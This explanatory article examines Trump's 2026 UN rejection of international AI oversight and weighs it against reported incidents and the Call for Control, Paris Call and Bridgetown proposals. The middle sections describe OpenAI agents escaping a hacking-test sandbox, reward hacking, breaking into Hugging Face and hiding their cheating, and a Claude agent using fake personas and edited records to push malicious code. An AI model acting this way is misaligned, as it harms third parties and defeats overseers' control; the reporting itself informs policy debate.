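Esther Brimmer, who handled relations with international organisations at the State Department from 2009 to 2013, did not read Trump's 2026 speech as a break with the UN. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), she notes that he attacked the "far-left agenda of globalist bureaucrats" but never threatened to leave, and that he thanked the Security Council for condemning Iran's attacks on shipping. His administration had just paid $725 million in overdue regular dues and $102 million for peacekeeping, although it still owed $4.2 billion. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly.

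Brimmer was surprised that the speech wasn't harsher. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing that afternoon, *Understanding Trump’s UNGA Speech* (2026), she said of Trump and the UN, "When he can use it, he will use it," and added that he would also insult it when he could. This fits his record on AI, since he wanted the UN's help with biological weapons in 2025 but did not want its help with AI in 2026.

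Brimmer also thinks the administration sees peace and security as the UN's main job, and preferably its only one. If so, the administration would see a role for the UN in AI that could threaten international security, though not in AI as a branch of the economy. Trump can keep AI out of the UN on these terms only if he denies or plays down the danger.

The policy hardly changed on 22 September 2026. The main difference was that Trump delivered the refusal himself, after leaving it to Kratsios and Lovelace for a year. He was also harsher than they had been. Lovelace had accused the UN of exceeding its mandate, a legal complaint, whereas Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" suggests bad faith.

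Trump was also answering different people. In 2025 American officials were mostly arguing with Europeans, the UN and China, and could say they were protecting American companies from foreign rules. By the time Trump spoke in 2026, Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, as Roytburg reported, so it was harder to claim that he was refusing on their behalf.

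## Does the evidence support calling the danger a hoax?

Trump's only argument in his UN speech for ignoring warnings about AI was that they came from the same people who, he said, had been wrong about a climate catastrophe. He did not discuss what AI systems had been doing. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. Nobody was hurt, and the incident was far from a robot takeover, but both companies had published accounts of it.

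### The climate comparison

Trump told the delegates that the people now raising the alarm about AI had once said global warming would kill everybody within 12 years. Borenstein, who checked this for the Associated Press, traces the number to a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The report covered the dangers of warming more than 1.5 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels, a limit governments had agreed to aim for. The IPCC expected extreme weather to become more dangerous, but did not say everyone would die. It said that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the following 82 years.

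Their forecast has held up well so far. The IPCC expected warming to reach 1.5 degrees between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate, and Borenstein reports that studies now project the world will pass that mark within the next few years. Trump also told the delegates that the planet had been cooling, but the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an agency of his own government, measured about 0.45 degrees of warming over the past 12 years. He implied that the name "climate change" was introduced to cover up a failed prediction, but governments put it in the IPCC's title when they founded the body in 1988.

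Some people did talk roughly as Trump described. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, said the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally. Mocking a politician for exaggerating is fair, but her remark isn't evidence against the scientists.

Most of the people warning about AI are also not the people who warned about the climate. Roytburg names Altman and Musk as supporters of Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the fears are overblown. Amodei and Altman run AI companies and had no part in the climate report. Musk is a little closer to Trump's description, since he sells electric cars and quit two of Trump's advisory councils in 2017 over the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Guterres fits it best, because he has warned about the climate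 throughout his nearly ten years in office and raised AI in his first General Assembly address. But he is a politician who passes on what scientists tell him, and he relies on different scientists for climate and AI. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks he now warns about.

Even if the climate warnings had failed and the same people had moved on to warning about AI, their record would be a reason to doubt only the claims that the public has to take on trust, such as Amodei's botnet forecast. The public can learn whether agents broke into Hugging Face without trusting Amodei, because Hugging Face recorded what they did.

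Trump could have made a stronger case against the AI companies by citing their record on AI. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full version of a text generator called GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A sceptic can reasonably trust the companies' predictions less because of this, but it isn't a reason to doubt their reports of things that have already gone wrong.

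### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so it can decide what safeguards they need. In July it was running ExploitGym, a very difficult test in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal service that fetched it for them.

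The trouble had begun in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August. Agents in training found that they could use the software service to leave messages for other agents and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a security problem on the same service in early July did not know how much the agents were using it to communicate. Staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

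The agents that caused most of the damage were stuck on test tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. The agents searched online for answers and worked out that Hugging Face might have them. They combined publicly visible login credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gaining full control of one, and took a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, they also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

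Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means that a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend. Here the agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face, but this did not raise their scores. Most had already found the hidden answer by cheating in a simpler way, but some had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

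OpenAI could also read the notes that its models write as they reason through a task. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but gave more weight to finding a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop private data from leaving. Such notes do not fully explain why a model acts as it does, but several agents had noted that Hugging Face was off limits, which makes it hard to believe that the agents mistook it for part of the test.

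Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Its AI-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and had more than 17,000 recorded actions to study, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and admitted its part on 21 July, ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

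This order of events is very hard to reconcile with a hoax. The victim published first and accused nobody. OpenAI then admitted an embarrassing failure. It says it paused some of its training at considerable cost, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A company selling to businesses has little to gain from the news that its agents steal passwords, even though AI companies do have a motive to make their products sound powerful.

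The harm was small. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Both companies had to repair systems and replace credentials.

Almost everything known about the agents' side of the incident comes from OpenAI's records, though outsiders checked some of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two people from METR, the testing organisation that Amodei recommended in his essay, and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI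 removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which included the attack on Hugging Face but not the first warning signs in May or most of the break-in at OpenAI itself.

### What the UN scientific panel concluded

On 21 September, the day before Trump spoke, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research, and collected no new data. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for the week when world leaders were in New York.

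The panel defines loss of control to include cases where people cannot reliably direct or constrain an AI system, as well as cases where they cannot stop it. By that definition, the July incident was a partial case. OpenAI failed to direct its agents or keep them in their sandboxes, but it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The panel argues that this success doesn't guarantee that future agents can be stopped, because more capable ones may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It notes that the July agents had already cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it.

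Bengio put the finding more dramatically in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. He said researchers had long warned that control could fail if an AI system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it, and that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only half right, because the servers at Hugging Face were real but the agents started from a laboratory test in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards. The incident is also weak support for the release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", since many of the usual safeguards were off.

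In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might occur. It also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Borenstein describes the brief as a warning of "a slight but real potential" for catastrophic and irreversible harm. "Real" is a fair summary, but readers who take "slight" as the panel's estimate will wrongly think that scientists have shown the risk to be low.

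The panel had also published a preliminary report in July. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the report said there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger on its own, since most ordinary software comes without one. It matters more when companies give agents passwords, money and hours of unsupervised work.

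Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) are more hostile to the brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and neglected the established remedy of holding companies liable. OpenAI's own account gives their argument plenty of support. The company had software to monitor its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

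Still, a company can be careless with a system that is also misaligned. If agents did only what their developers intended, OpenAI's carelessness would have done it no harm. Tucker and colleagues don't support Trump's claim of a hoax either, because they want companies to answer for what their agents do, and companies would have nothing to answer for if the danger were imaginary.

### The British test and other later evidence

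The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a similar experience in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or about one run in five.

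In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut the exercise down within an hour. AISI has found no harm from the attempts, though it thinks several came close to succeeding.

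AISI acknowledges that it contributed to this by deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' filters against hacking. A mistake in some of the instructions also led agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

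AISI's incident report calls the evidence mixed on whether the Mythos 5 agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a note in which the agent judged that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have thought the developers were part of the exercise. On 23 October, a month after Trump's speech, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why the model attempted the attack.

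This is the most troubling result of the affair because it rules out the most comfortable explanation, that the agent attacked only because it mistook the situation for a game. Clearer instructions would have fixed that. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less, which is encouraging, but their output also identified the situation as a test more often. A model that behaves well because it takes the situation for a test might behave worse when it doesn't.

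Anthropic had investigated incidents involving its own models and found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to do harm when narrowly pursuing a task. The company was most concerned by a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to get a malicious package onto PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install Python software.

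OpenAI kept finding more cases. Four days after the speech, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the company had notified dozens of outside parties about misbehaviour by its models during training and testing. Some agents had bypassed access controls, while others had only posted unwanted material on other people's websites, which the company calls "agent spam". The Hugging Face break-in remained the most severe case it had found, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

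### How far this is from AI killing everyone

Trump was mocking the idea that AI will kill everyone. None of these incidents shows that it will, and sceptics have good reasons not to extrapolate from them. Both of the best-documented cases were hacking tests, so the agents had already been told to break into something. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls ChatGPT normally has could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

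This is more reassuring for people who use chatbots than for others whose systems are connected to the internet. Developers have to test their strongest models, often before they have finished making them safe, and in July the agents escaped from a test environment of this kind.

The incidents also lack most of what a catastrophe would require. An AI system would have to keep running after its developer tried to shut it down, hold out against governments and companies with powerful AI of their own, and find a way to kill people on an enormous scale. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers. They got in one another's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. Hugging Face's security team stopped them on its own servers, and OpenAI later shut down the test runs they had come from. People who fear a catastrophe can explain why an AI system might hurt people, since the July agents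 had nothing against Hugging Face and still damaged it in pursuit of a score. But nobody has shown an AI system doing the other things a catastrophe would require.

Nobody can calculate the odds of AI destroying humanity, so researchers have asked people for their opinions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records of predicting world events gave a median estimate of about 0.4% for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, while AI experts gave a median of 3%. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These are guesses, and they predate the models that misbehaved in 2026. Even the lowest is about one in 250, and few governments would ignore a risk that large from a new virus.

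Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, faulted both leaders in an email to Borenstein. He wrote that one makes the issue "a science-fiction movie" and the other makes it "a nonissue", and that both push people to take sides instead of discussing which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control. The criticism of Trump is fair, but it is a bit hard on Guterres, who also asked for safeguards and a responsible pace of development. Guterres did talk about "killer robots", meaning weapons that select targets without human input, and that made the headlines, though such weapons have little to do with what happened at Hugging Face.

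Documented incidents show that frontier models working as agents have broken into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. No person directed the individual steps, and the operators were slow to notice. Any larger danger, including Amodei's botnet and an irreversible loss of control, is a forecast, and informed people draw different forecasts from the same record. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized inflated claims about AI for years, is harder to alarm, but in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he still thought the incident should be a wake-up call, with "lots of caveats".

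Trump attacked the people who gave the warnings, and the only claim he gave the General Assembly to check was one about the climate, which was false. He could have said instead that the forecasts are too pessimistic, and pointed out that the agents did little damage, that ordinary safeguards would probably have stopped most of it, and that OpenAI was already putting those safeguards in place. Other governments could have checked each of those points against the published reports.

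## What international control of AI was being proposed?

Trump did not say which "globalist scheme" he was rejecting. Two proposals fit the phrase best. Finland and Norway had published the Call for Control the day before, and António Guterres had asked the General Assembly for an international framework on AI risk shortly before Trump spoke. The UN also had its scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, both about a year old. Borenstein quotes Trump as rejecting "any attempt to construct" such a scheme, which is broad enough to cover an unfinished plan. That breadth matters because even the boldest of these proposals only asked governments to consider founding an institution.

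### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the appeal, which is about a page long, according to the Finnish president's office. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They presumably had OpenAI's July incident in mind, though they name no company. They then make requests of companies, governments and the UN's members.

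They want companies to adopt "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before customers can use a model and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. Amodei had proposed something similar nine days earlier, although he wanted the evaluators inside the company all the time.

Calling the tests "mandatory" is odd because the leaders address the request to companies, and a company can drop a testing rule it wrote itself. A test becomes mandatory when a government requires it by law and punishes companies that skip it. The leaders may well have had such laws in mind, but they did not promise to pass any. Testing before deployment would not have prevented the July break-in, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Outside evaluators would have had to check how OpenAI isolated its test machines as well as what the model could do.

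Governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They would also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. Sharing incident reports is probably the most practical idea in the appeal. A shared channel might have shortened the four-day gap in July between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

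The request to the UN's members comes closest to what Trump described. The leaders ask members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Verification means outsiders can check whether a company or country is keeping its commitments. A capability threshold is a level of ability chosen in advance as a warning sign, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help.

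The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the same General Assembly in December 1953. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to inspections, and it can report to the Security Council any country that breaks its commitments. The institution in the leaders' text would do less. It would "enable" verification and convene governments. Its job would also be harder, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but there is no agreed way to establish from outside what a data centre is training.

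Roytburg described the appeal as a demand by mostly European leaders for "binding safety measures". The word "binding" does not appear in the Finnish president's published text, and "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. "Mostly European" is just about right, since 11 of the 20 countries are in Europe. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the signatories at the launch. Few of the signatories could have ordered a leading AI developer to do anything, because hardly any of those developers are based in their countries.

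The title may also have caused some confusion. The leaders call for "control" of AI models, meaning that people should be able to direct and stop them, while Trump was talking about international bodies controlling the industry. A government could want a lot of the first kind of control without wanting any of the second. In principle, that describes Trump's own position, since he says a strong president is enough of a guardrail.

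### Guterres's request for "responsible pacing"

Borenstein reports that Guterres called for additional safeguards and asked the Assembly to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI." The word "pacing" had become common only ten days earlier, with Amodei's essay. Guterres used it more cautiously than Amodei had, asking governments to make a slowdown possible but not yet asking anyone to slow down.

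He had explained part of what he meant at a press conference on 16 September. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports him as saying that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied. So pacing presumably requires competitors to slow down together and outsiders to be able to check that they have. Amodei would agree, and his plan depends on both conditions. Neither man has specified what pace would be too fast.

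Guterres also asked on 22 September for work toward a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The proposal had little detail at that point, and we cannot tell from the name alone whether Guterres wanted a law. In UN usage, a framework can be a treaty, such as the 1992 climate convention, or a document that governments may use or ignore. The US government's own AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary guidance.

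Much of the UN chief's speech was about who holds power over AI. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he told the Assembly that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly decide the balance of power, and that this power is "highly-concentrated". He blamed the danger on a lack of accountability, not on the technology. Killer robots were the only thing he wanted to rule out altogether.

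### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Trump could also have meant the two UN bodies for AI that already existed, although neither can make a rule.

The scientific panel's members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality. Their yearly report covers only civilian AI, and the Assembly's resolution requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They can also publish shorter briefs, as they did on the July incident. The panel resembles the IPCC, its counterpart for climate research.

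The panel's members have no right to enter a company, see a model or demand documents. If companies disclosed less, the panel would have less to assess and could only complain. The United States voted against the panel's membership despite these limits.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with representatives of governments, technology companies, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Before the Geneva meeting, UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, described the Dialogue as a place for governments and others to share ideas, and noted that the earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France had produced only non-binding pledges.

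Sharing ideas is useful when most countries have had no say. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He hopes such talks will bring national rules closer together. When countries agree on how to test AI systems and who is responsible for them, "safety travels with the technology", he said, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe. A company would then face one set of tests instead of dozens, which American companies might like.

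### The Paris Call of November

On 9 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about 50 people that produced another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies signed it alongside governments.

Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The American companies were Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

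The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. So the American government was willing to discuss AI safety with other countries seven weeks after Trump's speech, but not to sign the resulting document.

The Paris Call is longer and more detailed than the Call for Control. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus particularly on hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agree to make evaluation results public in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They mention that an existing network of government AI testing institutes, which the United States helped found in 2024,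 could make test results easier to compare.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to keep a way of shutting down the models they run, even during training and internal use. In July, though, OpenAI could stop its agents only after it noticed them, so the ability to shut models down helps only if someone is monitoring them. The declaration also mentions real-time monitoring, in a passage on how companies should govern themselves.

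Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", subject to "existing practices and arrangements". Either phrase could let a company avoid outside evaluation. On models that anyone can download, developers only "acknowledge" that people can remove the safeguards. The signatories see value in better incident reporting, but they have agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

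The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities set or recognise. Because these authorities are national, no new international body would be in charge. It is also unclear which country's authority counts when a company in California sells to a customer in Oslo. If it is the company's home government, then American companies have promised to follow whatever the US government requires, which they would have to do anyway.

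Even the word "verification" seems to have been added late. It is missing from the Canadian copy's list of matters on which the participants want quick results, but it is in the copies that the Dutch government and the French presidency published. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc's article also notes that the companies share no limits on risk, which is the more serious gap. Two companies could test their models the same way, publish the same kind of results and still disagree about which model is too dangerous to release.

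### The request for a framework within a year

Two weeks later Guterres finally said what his framework should contain. He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. During the General Assembly's opening week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

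According to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, Guterres wants a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. He asked member states to develop it within a year and to tell one another about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

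This was an agenda for negotiations that had not begun. Guterres did not say who would carry out the independent oversight, what the overseers could demand from a company, or what would happen if it refused. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start negotiating and to finish by November 2027.

A year might be enough to agree on a voluntary document, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took about two years to negotiate its convention on AI, which deals with human rights and democracy and contains little about loss of control.

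Some of the Bridgetown proposals went further than Guterres's. Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of the sale. Macron said in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get market access. Both leaders were describing ways to pressure American companies without the US government's agreement.

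Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her claim seems fair, since participants asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Many of the countries at these meetings worry at least as much about being left out of AI as about losing control of it.

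### Could any of this bind the United States?

None of these plans could have bound the United States without its consent. The Call for Control is a joint statement that does not legally bind even the countries whose leaders signed it. The UN General Assembly could create an institution by majority vote and fund it from the UN budget over American objections, but the institution could inspect data centres in the United States only if the US government agreed.

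The same goes for Guterres's framework, whether it ends up as a recommendation or a treaty. Even signing a treaty does not always bind a country. Joe Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, but the United States is not bound by it because it never ratified it. The Security Council could impose stronger rules, but the United States could veto them, and neither the Call for Control nor Guterres's framework depends on a Council order.

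The scientific panel is the only part that the UN has started against American wishes. It can write about OpenAI or Google without US approval, but it has no other power over them.

Trump could still have had a reasonable worry. Governments often copy international standards into their own laws. If the UN agreed on a standard for frontier models, and Europe, Japan and Canada then required every company selling there to meet it, American developers would have to follow a rule that no American had voted for. That would be legal, and the United States could not veto it. But it would hardly be a global scheme, because each country would be making its own rules for its own territory, as Trump says the United States should.

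### What would change for an American company?

Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a new frontier model. It is much better at hacking than the last one, and the company wants to start selling it worldwide in March 2027.

If the company follows the Call for Control, it tests the model and lets outside evaluators examine it before March. But it can ignore the appeal and release the model on the same day without having to explain itself to anyone. If the proposed institution existed and the United States had joined it, the institution would call governments together when the model's hacking ability crossed a threshold, and they might press the company to wait. The leaders' text does not give the institution the power to stop a release, so states would have to add that power when they wrote its rules.

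The scientific panel would change nothing before the release. Its members might read the company's safety report in the spring and discuss the model in a brief or in their next yearly report. Someone from the company might then speak at the Global Dialogue in New York. Guterres's framework cannot affect a release in March, because he has given governments until November to write it. If they finish and the United States adopts it, the company's next model would go through common tests and an independent evaluation.

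Under the Paris Call, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to disclose a model's abilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation where they think it appropriate, and to be able to shut the model down. They risk embarrassment if they break these promises. Google and Meta have made no such promises.

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, which UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* calls the world's first comprehensive AI law. It applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that could pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A new frontier model would be far above that threshold.

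The San Francisco company would have to notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, which are separate from the duties on frontier models.

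Even the Act does not require a company to get a license. The company does much of the testing itself and can sell the model without waiting for the Commission to approve it. It could also release the model in the United States in March and in Europe later or not at all. Meta kept a model out of Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have trouble regulating a model that a company keeps for its own use.

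Of these arrangements, only a 2024 European law, unrelated to the UN, could cost an unwilling American company money in December 2026.

### Can such rules work without the United States?

Some of the proposals can go ahead, at least in part, without US approval. Governments can agree on how to test models, publish their findings and warn one another about incidents. American companies often cooperate with foreign testers voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July.

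Macron's idea of making market access conditional would put pressure on companies that prefer not to cooperate. Few would want to lose access to the EU's market of about 450 million people. But a company could refuse to sell a model with a kill switch to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, so small countries would need to bargain as a group. The Paris Call would also need rewriting first, because a customs officer or a court cannot enforce "where appropriate".

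The United States could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considers unfair to American technology companies. European governments would have to decide whether an AI safety rule is worth a trade dispute, and a serious accident might change their decision.

The July incident began inside a developer's own test systems, where market rules are weakest, so a rule about what a company may sell in Europe would probably not have stopped it. Preventing that kind of accident requires knowing how developers train and test their models. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and only the American government can inspect them without their consent.

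The nuclear test ban shows that monitoring can sometimes work without full American participation. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty has never come into force. Its monitoring network was built anyway, with American help, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But AI monitors would depend much more on countries letting them in, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, while a company can train a dangerous model without anyone abroad noticing.

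The American refusal most weakens "responsible pacing". By Guterres's standard, a slowdown fails if it is isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. A slowdown without the United States would be all three, and without China it would hardly slow development. Even if the countries that signed the Call for Control held back every AI company on their territory, frontier AI would advance almost as fast.

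They have one stronger means of pressure, which none of the declarations mentions. The Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in theory restrict those machines until chip buyers accept inspections, but it would be opposing the United States, its most important ally, nearly alone, and there is no sign that it wants to.

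Two days after Trump's speech, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' calls but said the situation requires "practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The Paris and Bridgetown declarations have only partly provided these. Common tests and incident reports are practical, and they would be ready to use if a later American government, or this one after an accident, changed its position.

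International control of AI could take a long time to establish. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

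## How did other governments and AI company leaders respond?

Most of what other leaders said about AI that week differed from Trump's speech but did not respond to it. They were reading prepared statements. Borenstein reports their remarks alongside Trump's but quotes no president or prime minister replying to him. Speakers who came after Trump kept using the term "artificial intelligence". The closest thing to an argument came the next day in the Security Council, where the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international standards and Trump's science adviser opposed any new structure of global governance.

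### Presidents and prime ministers

French President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly, "We must act now to protect our children and our young people." He seemed more worried about teenagers using chatbots than about AI agents breaking into servers. Global Times reported that he also wanted governments to be able to audit AI models themselves rather than "depend on a handful of private actors", and wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models. But he accepted that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part, so he disagreed with Trump about oversight but not clearly about the speed of AI development.

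Alexander Stubb of Finland, who had helped launch the Call for Control the day before, said, "We can compete, cooperate or slow down," and chose cooperation. That leaves open whether the cooperating countries would then agree to slow down, which is what Trump would object to most.

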